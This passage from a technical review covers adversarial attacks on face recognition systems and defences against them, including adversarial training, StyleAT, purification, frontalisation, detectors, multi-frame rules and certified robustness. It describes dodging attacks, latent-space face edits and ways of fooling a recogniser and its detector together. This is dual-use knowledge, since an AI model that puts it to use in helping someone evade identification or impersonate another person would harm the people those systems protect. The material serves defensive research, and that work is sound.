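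With the defence, the ordinary error rate rose from 0.4% to 8.7%, though some of the increase may reflect different training photographs. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) reports a closer comparison, testing one architecture, Inception-V3, with and without PGD training at about the same pixel limit. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 93.3% on the FaceScrub collection and from 91.2% to 83.4% on CelebA, so errors roughly doubled. These networks named people from a fixed list, which is easier than comparing strangers.

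Adversarially trained networks lose further accuracy in poor light. Besides the large losses at reduced contrast, Kang and colleagues found that a change of brightness lowered the accuracy of the seven adversarially trained networks by 5.7 percentage points on average, compared with 0.7 for undefended networks. Random noise lowered their accuracy by 17 points, about the same as for undefended networks, so the training did not make them generally tolerant of noise. Kang and colleagues did not test the defended networks on turned heads.

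### Training on relit and turned faces

Developers can also train a network on the changes that light and pose cause. Kilany and Mahfouz describe "one-to-many" methods, which use 3D models or image generators to make several poses from one photograph. If R(x, θ) is photograph x under light or pose θ, this kind of training solves

minimise over ω: E[ L( f(R(x, θ)), y ) ],

where E is the average over random settings. A defence against a search would replace the average with a maximum over θ.

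Random tests can miss harmful settings when those settings are rare. Suppose a network fails in 0.1% of conditions. A random sample of 1,000 conditions has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including none of the failures. If it includes one, that condition gets only a thousandth of the weight in the average loss, so it has little effect unless its own loss is very large. An attacker can find such a condition directly by following the gradient. In the adversarial relighting experiments, a search harmed recognition far more than random light within the same limit on each coefficient. A developer who trained and tested with random light could therefore miss most of the problem.

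Random variation in the training data is still useful. Ruiz and colleagues lowered similarity at full profile by leaving turned faces out of the training set, which shows that covering ordinary poses matters. Random variation widens the score margin in the conditions most users meet, but it does not guarantee robustness in the worst ones.

Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*, put a search inside the training loop. Their attack, BoundStyle, edits a face through the latent code l of StyleGAN3. If G is the generator and xₑ an enrolled picture of the same person, the attack solves

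minimise over δ: s(G(l + δ), xₑ), with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ β.

The limit β is meant to keep the person recognisable to human observers. The search may change pose, expression and age together within this limit. BoundStyle ran about 9.5 times as fast as DiffPrivate, the strongest earlier attack of this type. An even shorter version was fast enough to attack pictures during training.

StyleAT then fine-tunes an existing recogniser on clean pictures, edited pictures, and edited pictures with a small pixel perturbation on top. For each person, the training compares the altered picture a with another picture p of the same person and with the most similar picture n of somebody else in the batch. The loss is

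max( s(n, a) − s(p, a) + μ, 0 ),

so it disappears only when the right person scores higher than the look-alike by at least μ. With scores of 0.50 for the right person and 0.40 for the look-alike, and μ = 0.20, the loss is 0.10.

Shapira and colleagues mainly tested attackers with full access to both the recogniser and the defence. StyleAT gave an increase of up to 28.6% in the share of genuine pairs that the system still matched under BoundStyle, compared with at most 6.0% for defences designed for other attacks. Against DiffPrivate, which was not used in training, the increase reached 46.3%. Training against a weak search can therefore help against a stronger one, which is the best sign so far that this approach generalises beyond the edits used in training.

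The size of the gain on turned heads is less clear. The edits mix pose with other changes, and the figures are the best results across several settings. DiffPrivate also adds nearly invisible pixel changes, so StyleAT's pixel training may account for part of the 46.3%. The test used 216 pairs from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, with a false match rate of 1%. A rate of one in a million would require a higher threshold, which would leave a much smaller margin against dodging. Shapira and colleagues also submitted every picture as a file rather than presenting it to a camera.

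### Filters and purification

Filters are attractive because an operator can quickly add them to an existing system. A single attack is not enough to judge them, as the table shows. JPEG compression made the pixel-limited attack harder, but gave no protection against the attack that minimises the overall length of the perturbation. Against that second attack, random resizing and padding did almost as well as PGD training, with hardly any loss of accuracy. However, the attacks that Yang and colleagues describe follow the gradient of one picture at a time. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many random resizings, as the makers of printed patterns do over poses.

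Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, tested JPEG compression, blurring, median filtering and reducing the number of brightness levels on a FaceNet-type system. Each defence was only partly effective. JPEG compression at quality 50 gave the best compromise, though median filtering preserved ordinary accuracy slightly better. Mahmoudifar warns that such tests can overestimate robustness when the attack does not adapt to the filter.

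DiffPure, a purification defence, adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to recover clean pictures from noisy ones. In Shapira and colleagues' experiments, it helped against DiffPrivate but was worse than no defence against BoundStyle. A likely reason is that removing noise can erase a fine pixel pattern but keeps an edit that makes a face look slightly older or turned, because the edited face is already a plausible picture. The process may also blur some of the details that still identify the person.

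Purifying every picture also alters the faces of honest users, which can cause extra false rejections. Kilany and Mahfouz describe systems that try to avoid this by purifying only the pictures a detector has flagged. The defence then fails whenever the detector misses the attack.

### Removing the light or turning the face frontal

Some systems try to standardise the face before the network sees it. The classic matte model suggests how to remove uneven light. If f̂ is the estimated shading at a pixel and g is the shading under even light, the corrected brightness is

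I′ = I · g / f̂.

This correction uses the relighting formula in reverse, and it should help against a lamp that makes large, smooth changes. It can also amplify a digital attack. At a pixel with an estimated shading of 0.2 and a target of 0.8, the correction multiplies the pixel's value by four, so a perturbation of 8/255 becomes 32/255. A network trained to withstand 8/255 would then face much larger changes than it was trained for. The correction also doesn't remove a finely projected pattern, because nine smooth lighting coefficients can't describe one.

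Chen and colleagues proposed comparing the directions in which brightness rises as a substitute for an illumination invariant. This method has a similar weakness, because it can be very sensitive to faint edits even though strong lamps do not affect it. If the brightness of a smooth cheek rises by 2/255 from one pixel to the next, an attacker can reverse the direction by lowering the brighter pixel by 2/255 and raising the darker one by the same amount.

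Another option is to project the image onto the claimed person's nine-dimensional subspace, which removes any perturbation perpendicular to it. But the result is always a weighted sum of that person's own basis images, even when the original image shows an impostor. A network that receives only the projected image might therefore accept almost anyone. A nearest-subspace classifier avoids this by using the part of the image the projection removes.

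Frontalisation software redraws a turned face as if it were facing the camera. Georghiades and colleagues did the opposite, warping frontal pictures to other viewpoints, which required the shape of each person's face. Newer methods, which Kilany and Mahfouz call "many-to-one", train autoencoders or image generators to produce the frontal view. This makes faces easier to compare, but a strongly turned picture doesn't show the far cheek, so the software has to generate it. If it mirrors the visible cheek, it also copies any sticker there. Even without mirroring, a part of the face turned 60 degrees away from the camera appears at half its full width, so the software doubles that width and stretches any pattern on it.

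Both kinds of preprocessing can themselves be attacked. An attacker who knows the frontalisation network can use the chain rule to compute gradients through it, as Liu and colleagues did with their renderer. Parlayıcı and colleagues restored much of their attack's success by including alignment in the optimisation, which suggests that other preprocessing may be vulnerable in the same way. A convincing test would optimise the attack through the preprocessing and compare the results with those for unattacked faces in the same light and pose, to distinguish resistance to the attack from a general improvement in recognition.

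### Detectors, more frames and other sensors

A detector can reject a suspicious picture instead of repairing it. Shapira and colleagues point out that this solves only part of the problem, because a user may have applied a harmless beauty filter, and even a perfect detector of edited pictures does not identify the person shown. Detectors also often work poorly on pictures from new image generators.

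An attacker with access to both programs can fool them together. If D is the detector's score and T the level at which it raises an alarm, a dodging attack can solve

minimise over x′: s(x′, r) + c · max(D(x′) − T, 0),

with x′ still inside the permitted range and c setting the weight of the alarm. The second term vanishes once the picture passes the detector. Adversarial training can harden the detector too, but *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) notes that training on a single attack can make a network less resistant to others. It adds that few studies had tested adversarially trained deepfake detectors on transferred attacks or on data from a new source.

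Using several frames can help against both dodging and impersonation, but each needs a different matching rule. A watchlist camera can count a person as recognised if any frame matches. If it recognises a disguised person in only 5% of frames, the chance of at least one match over 60 independent frames is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. This rule also gives every innocent passer-by 60 chances of a false match, so the operator has to raise the threshold. To stop impersonators at a door, the system can require every frame to match. An impersonator who passes 30% of independent frames would then pass five in a row only 0.24% of the time.

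Real frames are far from independent. Someone who stands still under a projector gives the camera nearly the same picture thirty times a second, and Zheng and colleagues' stickers scored similarly at every light level tested. Frames from clearly different angles should be more useful, because a flat pattern distorts differently in each view.

A sticker changes the colour of a forehead but hardly its shape, so if the system also uses a depth camera, an attacker would have to defeat two different measurements. This protection exists only if the system compares the shape with the enrolled person's. Many depth checks only confirm that the face isn't flat, and a live person wearing a sticker passes them. Requiring two matches also increases false rejections. If each comparison independently rejects 1% of honest users, the combination rejects about 2%.

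Reported attacks have also succeeded against near-infrared and 3D recognition. However, fooling each sensor separately is a weaker result than fooling both at once, which an attacker in front of a combined system would have to do. An attacker who can inject data behind the sensors may be able to supply a matching picture and depth map.

### Certificates for pixel changes

A certificate can rule out stronger attacks within its stated region, which none of these tests can do. Pal and colleagues' certificate for unions of subspaces requires data to lie exactly on those subspaces. Randomised smoothing does not need this assumption and works with any network. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee for this method.

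The system makes many copies of the picture, adds independent random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of every copy, and takes a vote. Let p₁ be a lower bound on the share of votes for the winning answer and p₂ an upper bound on the share for the runner-up. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, gives the certified radius as

r = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ).

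The function Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. No perturbation shorter than r can change the vote, because a small shift of the picture moves the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, and most of the shifted cloud overlaps the original.

Face verification has two possible answers, match and no match. With σ = 0.25 and 90% of votes for a match, the certified radius r is 0.32. An aligned grey crop has 112 × 112 pixels, so a perturbation of that length spread evenly over the crop changes each pixel by 0.32/112, or about 0.7/255. The usual attack limit of 8/255 per pixel allows a perturbation of length 3.5, eleven times the certified radius. Brightening the whole face by a tenth of the brightness range is a perturbation of length 11.2, so the certificate covers almost no realistic change of light.

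The certified radius grows only slowly with a larger majority vote or more noise. A 99.9% vote raises it to 0.77, but establishing that share with 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 noisy copies, all with the same answer, for each comparison. Increasing σ to 1 gives a radius of 3.1, but the noise is then as large as the difference between black and white. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes this conflict between accuracy and robustness as inherent to smoothed models, although the method scales to large networks.

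Certificates also don't cover inputs outside their certified region. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) tests an attack that generates a new face instead of slightly perturbing an existing one. The attack targeted two adversarially trained recognisers and a certifiably robust one by Paik and colleagues. At least one of these models was vulnerable, and others resisted the attack. A successful attack on a certified model would not contradict its proof, because a newly generated face can lie far beyond the certified radius.

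### Certificates for light and viewpoint

Smoothing can also add noise to the light or pose instead of the pixels. Suppose a system renders a head at many random yaw angles around the observed one, with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, and 90% of the renders match. The formula then certifies that the vote will not change for turns of up to 12.8 degrees in either direction. This guarantee requires two successive turns to have the same effect as one turn by their sum. Adding a constant to the brightness meets that condition exactly, as long as no pixel saturates. Rotating a flat picture meets it only approximately, since each rotation resamples the pixels. The condition is even harder to meet when turning a head, because one photograph does not show the far side of the face.

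*Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues, 2022) combined smoothing with the StyleGAN generator. The study's different limits for the five attributes suit a version of smoothing that adds more noise in some directions than in others. Few faces received a certificate for the whole permitted range, and even that certificate would apply to the heads that StyleGAN generates along its pose direction, not to every photograph of a person who turns by the same amount.

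Testing a grid of conditions cannot prove that a system will recognise a face under the conditions between grid points. In 10-degree steps from −90 to 90 degrees, an angle takes 19 values, so a lamp that moves sideways and up or down has 19 × 19 = 361 directions. Adding the yaw and pitch of the head over the same range gives 361 × 361 = 130,321 combinations. A computer can render and check that many pictures of one person, but even if all of them match, the system could still fail with the lamp at 5 degrees, where the edge of the nose's shadow might cross an eye.

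To turn the grid into a proof, the tester needs a bound on how fast the score can change. Suppose the score provably changes by at most 0.02 for each degree in any of the four angles. A condition between grid points can be 5 degrees from the nearest one in every angle, or 20 degrees in total, so its score could be 0.40 lower. If the smallest margin on the grid is 0.10, the proof fails. With 2-degree steps, the score can drop by at most 0.08 and the proof succeeds, but the grid now has 91⁴, or about 69 million, combinations. The tester has to derive the bound from the renderer and the network, not from the differences between neighbouring grid points, because the score may dip sharply between them. The proof would cover only one distant lamp of fixed strength and one facial expression.

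Another approach calculates bounds for a continuous range of head poses. *Robustness Certification of Generative Models* (2020) encodes a picture of a turned head and its mirror image as lists of numbers. Decoding the points on the straight line between them produces heads at intermediate angles. The method then bounds how consistently a second network detects the same facial attributes along the whole line. In one example, the lower and upper bounds were 0.83522 and 0.83528, so the calculation can be very precise. However, this second network detects attributes and does not recognise people. Applying the result to a real camera would also require a bound on the difference between the decoded heads and photographs of the same person turning.
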